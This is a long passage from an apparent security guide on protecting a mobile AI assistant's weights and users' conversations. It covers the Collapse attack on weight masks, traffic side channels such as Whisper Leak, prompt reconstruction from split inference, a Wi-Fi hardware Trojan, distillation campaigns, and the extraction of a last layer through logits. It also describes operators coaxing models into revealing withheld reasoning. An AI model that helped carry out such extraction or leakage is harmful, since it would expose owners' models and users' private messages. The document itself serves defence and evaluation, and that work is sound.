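Collapse exploits the fact that none of the four operations mixes columns. Scaling and reordering preserve each column's direction, a mask on a few weights barely changes it, and a low-rank mask affects only a few directions. Many schemes also renew their secrets regularly, so the attacker can record several disguised versions of the same weights and use what they have in common to remove the masks. Finally, the attacker uses the public base model to restore the original order, then fine-tunes the copy on labelled answers amounting to at most 1 percent of the original training data.

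Zhou and colleagues tested five published schemes on four models. An attacker who ignored the disguised weights and trained the public model on the same small data set reached 62.5 percent accuracy on average. Collapse reached 90.3 to 90.6 percent, depending on the scheme, and a thief with the unprotected weights would have reached 91.1 percent. The largest model had 1.5 billion weights, half as many as the example assistant. The tasks were classification, so the tests do not measure how well a stolen copy writes.

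A scheme's own tests may be weak evidence of its security. *LoRO* (Xiong et al., 2025) reported that its scheme held thieves to a relative accuracy of 0.94, against at least 3.37 for its rivals. The protected model took 1.49 times as long to run as an unprotected one, compared with 112 times for running everything in the TEE. But LoRO's low-rank mask was no harder for the Collapse attack to defeat than the other masks.

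Zhou and colleagues conclude that, because of collapse, changing keys more often can make theft easier with these schemes, although it is usually good practice. Each change gives the attacker another view of the same weights. A completely random mask would not have this problem, since any number of new copies would look like noise.

Zhou and colleagues propose a repair that adds two operations to mix columns and rows, so that each exposed column blends at least two private ones. Against Collapse, this lowered the average accuracy of the stolen copies to 62.2 percent, the level reached by an attacker who ignores the weights. For one model on the film-review task, though, Collapse still did 1.31 times as well as that attacker. Zhou and colleagues don't claim that the extended scheme is secure against all attacks. They tested it only against the existing attack, without adapting that attack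 to the new operations, and ArrowCloak had looked just as good against ArrowMatch in 2025.

The prototype is also slow. One block of BERT-base took 903 milliseconds for a 768-token input, and the accelerator's calculations took only 5 of those. Data transfer and work inside the TEE took nearly all the rest. A better implementation than this Python prototype would be faster, but the time for a complete reply is a more useful measure for an owner than the number of multiplications saved.

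### What to ask a supplier

If a supplier offers the assistant's owner a split scheme for phones that cannot run the whole model in a TEE, the supplier should be able to prove that anyone who recovers the weights could also solve a specific problem that cryptographers believe is hard. Tests against known attacks are useful, but they cannot replace this proof. ArrowCloak argued the reverse, that anyone who could solve the hard problem could recover the weights, which leaves open easier ways to recover them.

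A security proof also depends on conditions. *SLIP* (2024), for example, splits each weight matrix so that the most sensitive part stays on a secure machine, and presents this method as provably secure. According to Saini and colleagues, the method adds a one-time random mask to the data. A builder who reuses these masks to save time loses the guarantee.

The owner should therefore ask whether every mask is fresh, and what the supplier means by "fresh". A new mixture of ten stored masks is not fresh, and neither is a new mask from a low-dimensional family. Fresh masks for both weights and data take a great deal of computation, so a supplier who promises them with little delay should explain who does that work and when. *SLIM*, by Wang, Guan and colleagues, describes the same dilemma in existing schemes. Those with security guarantees lose time in frequent exchanges with the TEE, while the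 fast ones are insecure.

The supplier must also assume that the thief knows the public base model. Keeping its name secret does not help for long, because a thief can read the shape of every matrix from the accelerator and try each public model that fits. In a test with GPT-2, Liu and colleagues scored how clearly the exposed columns matched each candidate. The right model scored 0.805 and an unrelated one 0.009.

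Preprints in this field need careful reading. Zheng and colleagues, for example, rate their own scheme above seven others, but the scheme applies to image networks. Their abstract also still contains the placeholder "replace with the concrete value or percentage" beside its speed figure.

### When there is no public base model

If a company trains its own model from scratch, a thief has no reference model to compare it with. When Liu and colleagues gave ArrowRevelio an independently trained GPT-2 model, it recovered only 0.09 percent of the pairings, and the rebuilt model performed about as well as guessing. ArrowMatch depends on the same comparison.

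This protection is limited because Collapse needs the base model only in its last stage. Without it, an attacker could still remove the masks with few directions and get nearly correct columns, though their order and lengths would be unknown. Nobody has shown how much work finishing the attack would take. The attack on reused masks doesn't need a base model.

An attacker can also use an earlier version of the private model as the reference, since a small update leaves most weights unchanged. An owner who relies on a secret base model must therefore keep every past version secret too.

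The example assistant uses a public base model, so its owner could leave that model unprotected and protect only what is private. If the adapters ran inside the TEE, the TEE would do 1/64 of the multiplications for each adapted matrix. It would also have to hide the adapters' outputs, because an adapter is linear and a thief who sees enough of its inputs and outputs can solve for it.

This approach runs into delays as well. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AegisGuard*, found that putting all adapters in the TEE causes too much traffic between the TEE and the accelerator. They shield only the adapters that matter most to a thief, which again requires the designer to judge correctly which parts are sensitive. This method also works only if the owner puts all private training into adapters, because main weights changed by fine-tuning need protection too.

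For phones without a suitable TEE, the model owner can use a split scheme to slow down casual copying, but should ship only a model they can accept losing.

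## Protecting what travels over the air

A phone that lacks suitable protected hardware can send its requests to an edge server, but the conversation crosses a radio link that anyone nearby can record. Phones that run the assistant themselves use the same link to download the model. Ordinary encryption hides the content of this traffic from an eavesdropper, but not the size and timing of the messages, and it does not protect against whoever holds the key at the far end.

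### What an eavesdropper could gain

| What crosses the link | Value to an eavesdropper | What encryption hides | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model file and updates | The phone's copy of the weights | The weights, since the owner encrypts the file before sending it | Size and time of the download |
| Adapters | Everything private about the model, for a thief who has the public base model | The adapter's weights | Size, which may show which feature has changed |
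| Prompts and answers | Users' messages | The text | Size and timing of each message, which can reveal the topic |
| Intermediate values in split inference | A way to work out the prompt | The values, while they travel | The values themselves, once they reach the server |

The mobile network's own encryption ends inside the operator's network, so the assistant needs TLS or an equivalent from the phone to the program that runs the model. On an edge server, that program sits inside the TEE. If TLS ended at a gateway in front of the TEE, the operator could read every message there.

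*Beyond Wireless Security* (Xie, Chen and Liu, 2026) warns that some developers may be tempted to weaken this protection to save time, and it lists high computational overhead among encryption's drawbacks. For this assistant, that overhead is negligible. The test board in the TZ-LLM study decrypted 8 GB in 0.9 seconds, so at that speed the assistant's 1.5 GB would take about 0.2 seconds.

### Secrecy without a key

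Physical-layer security relies on differences between radio channels instead of a key. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) measures how much stronger a signal is than the noise around it. A link can carry at most log₂(1 + SNR) bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth. If the eavesdropper's SNR is lower than the user's, the transmitter can mix the message with random bits, enough of them to use up everything the eavesdropper is able to decode. The user's better channel has room for both, and the user's device throws the random bits away. The capacity left for the message is the secrecy rate:

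[log₂(1 + SNR of user) − log₂(1 + SNR of eavesdropper)]⁺

The plus sign means that a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose the user receives the signal at 20 dB, which is 100 times the noise, and the eavesdropper at 10 dB, which is 10 times the noise. Then the secrecy rate is

log₂(101) − log₂(11) ≈ 6.66 − 3.46 = 3.20 bits per second per hertz.

On a 20 MHz channel, this gives 64 million bits per second, so the 1.5 GB model takes 188 seconds to download. An encrypted download could use the user's full 6.66 bits per second per hertz and finish in 90 seconds.

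Physical-layer security is attractive because no amount of computing power helps the eavesdropper. Cryptographers are replacing the older key exchanges in TLS because a future quantum computer could break them and decrypt old recordings, whereas a recording of a properly protected physical-layer transmission would stay useless.

That holds only if the transmitter has estimated the eavesdropper's channel correctly. If it plans for 10 dB and the eavesdropper receives 15 dB, the eavesdropper can decode 5.03 bits per second per hertz, but the random bits use up only 3.46 of these. The remaining 1.57 can reveal up to half of the message, and neither the transmitter nor the user would notice.

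### Fine-tuning at the edge and friendly jamming

*Resource Allocation and Secure Wireless Communication* (Wang, Wang and Zhao, 2024) presents an early design of this kind for large models. A company wants to adapt its model to data that users will not share, so it sends each user a small adapter and a cut-down copy of the rest of the model. The user trains the adapter locally and uploads it. An eavesdropper who intercepted the adapter might learn something about the user's data, so the design limits the upload to the secrecy rate. The upload time is the adapter's size in bits divided by that rate, and a rate of zero counts as a failed transmission.

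An algorithm then chooses each user's bandwidth, transmission power, processor speed and adapter size. In simulations, its allocations used about 44 percent less energy and 38 percent less time than an even division of resources. The secrecy part of the calculation assumes the strength of the eavesdropper's channel is known.

*Secure and Energy-Efficient Wireless Agentic AI Networks* (Song, Wang and Xu, February 2026) added jamming. A supervising model on an edge server assigns a task to some of the AI agents on nearby mobile devices, and the other agents transmit noise to jam the eavesdropper. Suppose a chosen device and the eavesdropper both receive the signal at a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, so the secrecy rate is zero. If the jamming increases the noise at the eavesdropper tenfold, the rate rises to 3.20. But the jamming also reaches the chosen device, and if it doubles the noise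 there, the rate falls to 2.21.

Song and colleagues report that their scheme uses up to 59.1 percent less energy than others. That figure matches the computing energy saved, with 50 agents, by choosing agents carefully instead of at random, so it is weak evidence about the jamming. The jamming appears to use little energy. With 30 agents, all transmissions, including the noise, took about 77 joules, compared with 11,900 for computation. However, the radio part was simulated, and the simulation allowed up to 3,000 seconds per task.

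The design also depends on knowing the eavesdropper's channel. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the usual methods cannot measure this channel when the eavesdropper is passive. They assume that the base station can instead find the eavesdropper by scanning its surroundings with its beams, a technique known as integrated sensing and communications. Such a scan may show where objects are, but not which bag in a café contains a recorder. Their simulation has a single eavesdropper with one antenna at a fixed point 212 metres from the base station.

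A real eavesdropper could do better with little effort. In the simulation, signal power falls with the square of the distance, so an eavesdropper about three times as far away as the user is 10 dB worse off. The eavesdropper could make up that difference by moving to the next table or by using a receiver with ten antennas, which can gather about ten times the signal power. Either change reduces the secrecy rate in the earlier example from 3.20 to zero.

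### Hiding the transmission itself

Xie and colleagues propose covert communication, in which the transmitter keeps its signal so weak that an observer cannot distinguish it from background noise. They argue that an attacker cannot attack a transmission without noticing it. A server's emissions also reveal when it is busy, so Xie and colleagues would run dummy matrix multiplications to make it look equally busy all the time, which uses extra energy.

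| | Encryption | Physical-layer security | Covert communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it hides | Content | Content | The fact that somebody is transmitting |
| What it depends on | Secret keys and a hard mathematical problem | An eavesdropper with a worse channel | A signal that stays below the eavesdropper's noise |
| Where protection ends | At the program that holds the key | At the receiving antenna | At the receiving antenna |
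| Time to send 1.5 GB on 20 MHz | 90 seconds | 188 seconds | 73 minutes, if the user receives the signal at a tenth of the noise |

Covert communication could carry a text conversation, but it is too slow for sending the model itself. Neither radio method protects messages from the mobile operator, which receives them at its own antenna. Both may be useful alongside encryption in a military or industrial network that controls the area around its antennas. A consumer assistant has no such control and should rely on encryption.

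Xie and colleagues also describe a jammer that corrupts a few bits so that "do not" in a prompt becomes "do". Encryption with a check value, as in TLS, defeats this attack because the receiver rejects any altered message. The jammer can still block the service, in which case the phone has to use its own model.

### What streamed answers reveal

Most services send each token as soon as the model generates it, so that the user can start reading. Because TLS adds a constant number of bytes to each message, the encrypted size reveals the length of the text inside.

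Suppose an answer begins "You may have diabetes" and each word is one token, sent in its own message. Including leading spaces, the four tokens have 3, 4, 5 and 9 characters. If packaging and encryption add 120 bytes to each message, an eavesdropper records messages of 123, 124, 125 and 129 bytes. The eavesdropper can learn the 120-byte overhead by chatting with the same service, then subtract it to get the token lengths. Many phrases fit the lengths 3, 4, 5 and 9, but far fewer sensible texts fit a sequence of fifty lengths.

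Weiss and colleagues used this in 2024 by training a language model to guess text from such patterns. They reconstructed 27 percent of the answers and inferred the topic of 53 percent, according to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). *NetEcho* (2025) targets whole conversations. Its attacker first sends their own prompts to the service, records the text with the traffic it caused, and then uses these records to interpret the victim's traffic.

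Sending several tokens together hides their individual lengths, but packet sizes and timing remain visible. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether these alone could reveal a conversation's topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They then mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations, holding back 20 of the 100 versions for testing.

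The researchers scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged conversations that are about the topic, and recall is the share of conversations about the topic that the classifier flags. A perfect classifier scores 100 percent. The best classifier for each model scored between 71.2 and 100 percent. According to the paper's text, this score was above 98 percent for 17 models, but its table shows only 12.

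An observer of a real network would see very few conversations about money laundering, so McDonald and Bar Or projected how the classifier would perform with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every relevant one. For 17 models, it could still catch a fifth of the relevant conversations with no false alarms.

This projection is fragile. The published percentages fit a test set of about 2,300 unrelated conversations, in which one false alarm corresponds to about 4.3 in 10,000. One mistake in the test would therefore have cut the projected precision from 100 percent to

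0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 4.3) ≈ 4 percent.

McDonald and Bar Or advise reading their results cautiously. The 100 versions were also close paraphrases of one question and probably got similar answers, so a broader topic may be harder to recognise. But the classifiers kept improving with more training data, and an observer who follows one person for months can combine many weak signals.

### What the providers changed

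| Defence | Score before | Score after | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add text of random length to each message | 97.5% | 92.9% | A few extra bytes |
| Send five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% | Text appears in small jumps |
| Insert fake messages at random moments | 98.1% | 93.3% | Two to three times the traffic |

These scores are for GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model that benefited unusually little from the defences. For most other models McDonald and Bar Or tested, sending at least five tokens at a time removed most of the risk.

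After being notified in June 2025, OpenAI and xAI introduced fixes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Microsoft's public account, *Whisper Leak* (2025), explains that OpenAI added a field named "obfuscation" filled with random text of varying length. Microsoft's Azure service copied this, and Mistral's "p" parameter has a similar effect. Other providers declined to change anything or did not reply.

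Microsoft considers the remaining risk on Azure no longer practical, and the projection supports this view despite a score of 92.9 percent. Before any fix, Microsoft's hosted GPT-4o mini scored 93.4 percent in the main test, yet an observer trying to catch a tenth of the relevant conversations would have faced about 42 false alarms for every correct alarm.

A stronger defence is practical for the example assistant. McDonald and Bar Or note that sending messages of uniform size at a fixed rate protects well but uses more bandwidth and adds delay. For text, the bandwidth is small. If the server writes 50 tokens a second, it produces about 23 characters every tenth of a second. It could pad each batch to 256 bytes and send one every tenth of a second, which takes about 20,000 bits per second. The eavesdropper would then learn only how long the answer took, and the server could round that up.

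Newer experiments show that encrypted traffic can reveal more than a conversation's topic. For *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 encrypted conversations with ten open models. Their classifier used only the size, time and direction of each packet, and it identified the model correctly 97.7 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing. It also sorted prompts into six categories, such as summarising and writing code, with 76.7 percent accuracy. When teams of AI agents worked on a task together, it recognised which of ten kinds of task they were doing in up to 90.7 percent of cases.

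Rewording the prompts weakened the model's fingerprint but did not erase it. The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew every possible answer in advance and could tell where each conversation began and ended. The benchmark has only ten prompts per category, repeated 100 times for each model.

All these classifiers also need training for each service, and *Detecting Shadow AI* points out that they give only a probability and cannot tie traffic to a user or program. McDonald and Bar Or, like Pouryousef and colleagues, captured packets on computers at the ends of the connection rather than recording radio signals. A mobile operator or the owner of a Wi-Fi router has a similar view, but somebody with only an antenna first has to separate the assistant's packets from the phone's other traffic. Answers computed on the phone produce no traffic to analyse, so the assistant could handle sensitive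 subjects such as health there when the local model is good enough.

### Rebuilding prompts from split inference

In split inference, the phone sends the server a list of numbers for each token instead of the text. If the example assistant used 2,048 numbers of 16 bits, each token would take 4,096 bytes. A 1,000-token prompt would grow from about 4.5 KB of text to 4.1 MB, adding about half a second at 64 million bits per second. In return, the phone does little computing and the owner keeps most of the weights off the phone.

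*Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) treats the intermediate values sent to the server as a valuable target for an interceptor or a dishonest server, although designers often name privacy as another benefit of splitting the calculation because the values look meaningless. TLS protects the values from an interceptor, but the server needs them unencrypted to continue the calculation.

Fan and Wang (2026), in *What Does the Server See?*, showed how a server can turn them back into text. It knows the model, including the layers on the phone, and proceeds in three steps:

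1. It starts with random numbers in place of the prompt's tokens and runs them through the phone's layers.
2. It compares the result with what the phone sent and adjusts its numbers to reduce the difference, 2,000 times over.
3. It replaces each adjusted list of numbers with the token whose list is closest.

On Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 30 billion weights, this recovered more than 98 percent of the tokens in general questions and in patients' messages to doctors. The weakest result, on the smallest Falcon3 model, was 92 percent. The prompts were short, averaging 36 and 112 tokens. This works because, as Nikolaou and colleagues had proved earlier, different prompts almost always lead to different intermediate values, so a prompt whose values match exactly is almost certainly the right one.

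Running more layers on the phone does not prevent an attacker from reconstructing the prompt. In *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025) reconstructed a medical prompt of 4,112 tokens from the middle layer of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion weights. They scored 86.88 out of 100 on a measure of matching tokens that combines precision and recall. Early research on split models had found that reconstruction gets much worse with depth.

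An attacker without the weights can often identify the public model behind the private one and use that instead. If that fails, the attacker can train a model to convert intermediate values into text, a method that scored 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. The example assistant is built on a public model and puts its first layers on phones that anyone can buy, so an attacker would have most of what the stronger attack needs.

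Some designs also keep the last layers on the phone, so that the server never produces readable text. According to *From Prompts to Responses* (2026), the server can then collect the values it receives and sends back, and try to rebuild both the prompt and the answer.

Most defences against reconstruction distort the values. Dong and colleagues tested coarser rounding, randomly dropping values, adding noise to the input, and differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise. None stopped their attack without badly damaging the answers. Fan and Wang's attack also got past random noise and a defence that sets many values to zero. Their own defence, PriPert, calculates which disturbances hinder reconstruction most while changing the server's output least. They report much better protection with a small loss of quality, but they designed the defence against their own attack, and the ArrowCloak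 episode showed that such a test proves little.

*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) lists two further approaches that do not rely on blurring. One computes on cryptographically protected values, which Fan and Wang consider too slow for phones. The other runs the sensitive steps in a TEE, which is the practical choice for the example assistant. The phone should check the server's attestation report and then encrypt the values so that only the TEE can read them. Sending the prompt encrypted in the same way would be just as private and would use far less of the radio link, so split inference makes sense only for sharing out the computation or keeping weights off phones.

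### Weights hidden in Wi-Fi preambles

Encryption of the radio link relies on a trustworthy radio chip. In *Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels*, Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues (2025) added a hardware Trojan, a malicious change to a chip's circuits, that reads a model's weights from memory and transmits them hidden in ordinary Wi-Fi traffic. The attacker would be the chip's designer or manufacturer, or somebody who pays one of them.

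Every Wi-Fi frame starts with a preamble, a fixed pattern that lets the receiver detect the frame and tune in to it. The preamble includes 12 tones at set frequencies. The Trojan encodes one bit in each of eight tones, lowering the tone's strength by 15 percent for a 1 and leaving it unchanged for a 0. A special receiver nearby recovers one byte per frame by comparing these tones with the other four. Encrypting the frame's data doesn't protect the stolen byte, because the Trojan reads it from memory unencrypted and sends it in the preamble. The intended receiver had no more errors than usual, and the Trojan added about 1 percent to the transmitter's circuits.

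At one byte per frame, the number of frames is

frames = weights × bits per weight ÷ 8.

Barbaza and colleagues calculated that a busy connection sends about 3,105 frames a second. At that rate, their largest test model, a 21.9 MB image classifier, would leak in 1 hour and 58 minutes. With a strong signal of 30 dB, one pass gave a copy as accurate as the original. At 20 dB, about 7 bits in 10,000 arrived wrong, which ruined most of the models. Nine passes with a majority vote on each bit repaired them, which would take almost 18 hours for the largest model.

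The example assistant's 1.5 GB file would therefore need 1.5 billion frames, which take about 17 days of uninterrupted transmission at 1,000 frames a second and more than five days at 3,105. The receiver also has to stay within Wi-Fi range, about 30 to 50 metres indoors, which is hard with a phone that moves around but easy with a camera or a robot that streams video all day. Adapters are much more exposed. At 16 bits per weight, the adapter for one matrix takes 131,072 frames, or just over two minutes at 1,000 frames a second, so the adapters for fifty such matrices would leak in under two hours.

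Barbaza and colleagues did not demonstrate a complete attack. Their test board had no room for an AI accelerator, so they fed the weights to the transmitter from outside. They also assume that the weights are stored on the same chip as the radio. A 1.5 GB model is too large for that and would normally be stored in separate memory chips, and many phones also have a separate Wi-Fi chip. A Trojan would then have to intercept the weights as they pass through the processor and send them to another chip, which nobody has shown. An adapter on a small robot controller with built-in Wi-Fi is closer to the tested case.

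The assistant's owner can do little to detect a chip altered to leak model weights over its radio. Taking the chip apart destroys it, and a comparison requires another chip known to be clean. Classifiers can learn to recognise known covert channels in recorded signals but may miss new ones. A phone maker that designs its own chips can do better by checking the design files for paths from the weight memory to the radio. Because this attack requires control over chip design or manufacturing, the owner should address it by choosing suppliers carefully, but only after encrypting the model files and padding the streamed answers.

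## Limiting copying through queries and recognising copies

A customer can copy the assistant using only its readable answers to queries, without a radio receiver or a doctored chip. The owner can make copying slower and more expensive, and can sometimes recognise the resulting copy, but cannot rule out copying while the service still answers questions.

### Training on another model's answers

Researchers often call the victim the teacher and the surrogate the student. The attacker starts with a public model, collects prompts about the skills worth copying and stores the teacher's answer to each one. Training then adjusts the student's weights until the student tends to produce the stored answers. The US think tank CNAS (2026) points out that a developer can target specific skills by choosing the prompts. According to *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model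 Forum, the student's abilities depend partly on how many answers the attacker can get and how much computing power is available for training. The owner cannot control the attacker's computers, so every defence targets either the number of answers or their content.

Copiers can also use a teacher model to grade answers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek had Anthropic's Claude models score answers against a list of criteria. Such scores can be used directly in reinforcement learning, which improves a model by rewarding its better attempts. Because a score takes only a few tokens, limiting answer length would barely affect this kind of copying.

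### What probabilities and reasoning add

At each step, a language model gives every possible token a probability and then picks one. Text alone shows only the pick. Suppose the assistant gives "yes" a probability of 70 percent and "no" 30 percent. A customer who sees only words has to ask the same question many times to discover this. After n independent replies, the typical error of the estimate is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ n). Reducing the error to one percentage point takes

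n = 0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 0.01² = 2,100 replies.

An interface that reports probabilities gives the same information in one reply.

Reasoning traces, the intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer, are also valuable because they can contain information that the final answer leaves out. In *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026), student models scored 67.8 percent in mathematics when they learned from a teacher model's full output and 31.4 percent when the reasoning was removed. Removing the reasoning did not affect their coding performance.

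OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, compares student models that started from the same model and learned from a teacher's work on coding and defensive security. Some saw the teacher's exact reasoning, while others saw only the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that users see. The students with the exact reasoning usually did better at first. After further reinforcement learning, they led only at the largest computing budget tested, according to OKDiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*. The ordinary answers and summaries that honest customers need therefore already pass on much of the skill.

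### An interface that leaked part of the weights

Customers can sometimes recover weights, too. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed this for the last layer of several commercial models.

The last layer computes a score for every token in the vocabulary by multiplying a list of h internal numbers by a weight matrix W, which has one row per token. Because h is much smaller than the vocabulary, the scores cannot vary freely. For example, suppose a model has three tokens and h = 2, and the rows of W are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). If the internal numbers are a and b, the scores are a, b and a + b, so the third score is the sum of the first two for every prompt. Someone who collects enough outputs can find this pattern, conclude that h is 2, and work out W except for an unknown mixing of its columns.

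Commercial services showed the probabilities of only the top few tokens, but they also let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely, which developers use to control the format of answers. Together, these features allowed Carlini and colleagues to reconstruct the full list of scores a few tokens at a time. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the last layers of two older models, ada for about $4 and babbage for about $12, and found that h was 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. For two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, they recovered only h, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost up to $2,000 for one and $8,000 for the other. OpenAI confirmed the values of h.

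OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to prevent the attack or make it more expensive. Forbidding customers to use both features in one request makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method beyond one layer, because the calculations in the earlier layers are not linear.

If the example assistant had h = 2,048 and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, its last layer would hold about 205 million weights, or 7 percent of the model. The attack would reveal only what fine-tuning changed in that layer, since the rest is already public. The owner can easily prevent this by returning text without probabilities and replacing the adjustable token settings with a list of forbidden tokens.

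### The campaigns of 2026

In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and its answer.

| Company | Exchanges | Skills it sought | What tied the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, answers to political questions that would pass censorship | Shared payment methods, synchronised traffic, and request data that led to particular researchers |
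| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Coding, use of tools, operating a computer, vision | Request data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and use of tools by AI agents | Request data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its product plans |

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with other customers' requests. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

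In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list of companies in a joint advisory. The US agencies accuse the six companies of extracting billions of tokens since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They consider distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

The advisory contains some inconsistencies. The agencies list GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. They also list gpt-oss-20b among Moonshot's sources, although OpenAI lets anyone download that model. These inconsistencies do not refute the accusation, but they are a reason to give more weight to the companies' own reports, which explain how they linked the accounts.

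OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes attempts in July to extract reasoning that OpenAI withholds from customers. On 24 and 25 July, more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests with a pattern typical of such attempts, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI's software sent customers the reasoning in encrypted form, and they returned it with their next request. The operators got models to repeat the hidden text in readable form without breaking the encryption. The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities* reports that OpenAI attributes a core group of the accounts to people associated with Moonshot, but does not know whether everyone involved belonged to one operation.

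In July, Moonshot denied that it had created its Kimi K3 model by distillation, but the denial came before the September accusations and so does not answer them. Also in July, Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought it too soon to judge whether Moonshot had copied from OpenAI. When Anthropic accused Z.AI in October of copying Claude for its GLM-5.3 model, Z.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

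### An ordinary technique

Neither Anthropic nor the agencies object to distillation itself. CNAS cites Black Forest Labs, which distilled its best image generator into smaller models that anyone can download, and notes that OpenAI sells distillation tools to businesses. Apple's distillation from Google's Gemini models is also authorised. Fortune (2026) describes the dispute over Anthropic's accusation as being about where "industry standard practice begins".

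The dispute is therefore mainly about permission. Fraudulent accounts and hidden locations are good evidence that somebody knew they lacked permission. It is harder to establish how much a company gained, because query records show what a lab asked but not how it used the answers or how its model would have performed without them. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges, for example, were less than 1 percent of the total Anthropic reported. The accusers also have their own interests, since they sell competing models, and Anthropic cites the campaigns as an argument for restricting chip exports to China.

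Semafor's *OpenAI's Brockman says distillation is a technical problem* (2026) reports Brockman's view that technology offers a way to solve the distillation problem. The assistant's owner needs both legal and technical protection. Terms of use that forbid training competing models on the answers make a later complaint possible, and technical limits reduce the number of copies.

### Why sites have to pool their records

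The average account in Anthropic's February report was not especially busy:

16,000,000 exchanges ÷ 24,000 accounts ≈ 667 exchanges per account.

Over a month, that is about 22 requests a day, which an honest heavy user could match. If the assistant ran at six regional sites, as AT&T's AI servers do, and an attacker spread each account's requests evenly over them, each site would receive 111 requests per account, fewer than four a day. A site that counted only its own traffic would therefore record only light use.

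Looking at what the requests contain helps, but again only with enough of them. Suppose that 1 percent of honest requests happen to resemble copying, for example because they ask for detailed reasoning in a fixed format. An attacker hides the real queries among ordinary ones, so that 3 percent of each account's requests look this way. The distance between the two, measured in standard deviations of the honest count, is

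(0.03 − 0.01) × √n ÷ √(0.01 × 0.99),

where n is the number of requests. For 667 requests the distance is 5.2, and for 111 requests it is 2.1. Dividing the records among k sites shrinks the distance by a factor of √k.

| Records used | Suspicious requests needed to raise an alarm | Copying accounts caught | Honest accounts of equal volume wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One site, 111 requests | 3 | 65% | 10% |
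| All six sites, 667 requests | 20 | About 50% | 0.002% |

With separate records, the owner would have to wrongly accuse one honest user in ten to catch two thirds of the copying accounts. Pooling the records would reduce wrongful accusations to about one honest user in 50,000 while still catching half of the copying accounts.

An attacker can get around limits on single accounts by opening more of them. In the July campaign against OpenAI, each user sent about four of the telltale requests in two days. In a separate case described by Tom's Hardware, Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude within ten days through 5,380 accounts, or fewer than six a day from each. A per-account limit low enough to stop this would also stop ordinary customers. The owner has to find linked accounts by looking for shared payment methods, matching schedules or prompts built on the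 same template. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which is harmless alone but a clear sign of copying when variations arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

The NSA, CISA and FBI report that copiers also move between companies, switching automatically to another route when a provider blocks them. The agencies recommend that model companies, cloud platforms and resellers compare their records. The assistant's owner, the mobile operator and the cloud company would all have to take part, since each sees a different share of the traffic.

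Pooled records protect the edge servers and especially the larger model in the cloud. They do not protect the model on the phone, because no server counts the requests made to it.

### What pooling costs in privacy and delay

A service needs to pool users' queries to stop people from evading limits with many accounts, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this creates significant privacy risks. For the example assistant, a central store of prompts would remove much of the protection gained by running the model inside a TEE, because a single break-in would expose every user's messages.

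To send less data, the software inside the TEE could turn each prompt into a short fingerprint of its structure and send this with an account number and the time, while the text stays at the site. If 5 million users each made 22 requests a day and each record took 64 bytes, the pool would grow by only about 7 GB a day.

Fingerprints also leak information. If anybody can calculate them, a curious employee can fingerprint a guessed prompt and search for users who sent it. Including a secret key in the calculation prevents this, as long as the employee cannot use the key. Changing the key every month limits the damage from a leak, but prevents comparisons between months. An ordinary cryptographic fingerprint changes completely when one word changes, so it misses variations on a template. A fingerprint that stays similar for similar prompts would catch them, but would also reveal more to an intruder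 about what people wrote.

Checking each request at a central server before answering could delay the user by up to 100 milliseconds, which matters for speech but hardly for text. The sites can avoid this delay by answering at once and sending their records in batches, but the attacker then keeps whatever arrives before the owner notices. In a campaign of 16 million exchanges over 30 days, or about 370 a minute, the attacker would collect 3,700 answers during a ten-minute batch, or 0.02 percent of the total. In two hours, the attacker would collect 44,000, or under 0.3 percent. Anthropic often closes accounts less than two hours after a campaign starts, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). The owner can therefore avoid delaying users and use the time for a more careful check.

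### Comparing the defences

| Defence | Effect on copying | How a copier may get round it | Cost to honest users |
|---|---|---|---|
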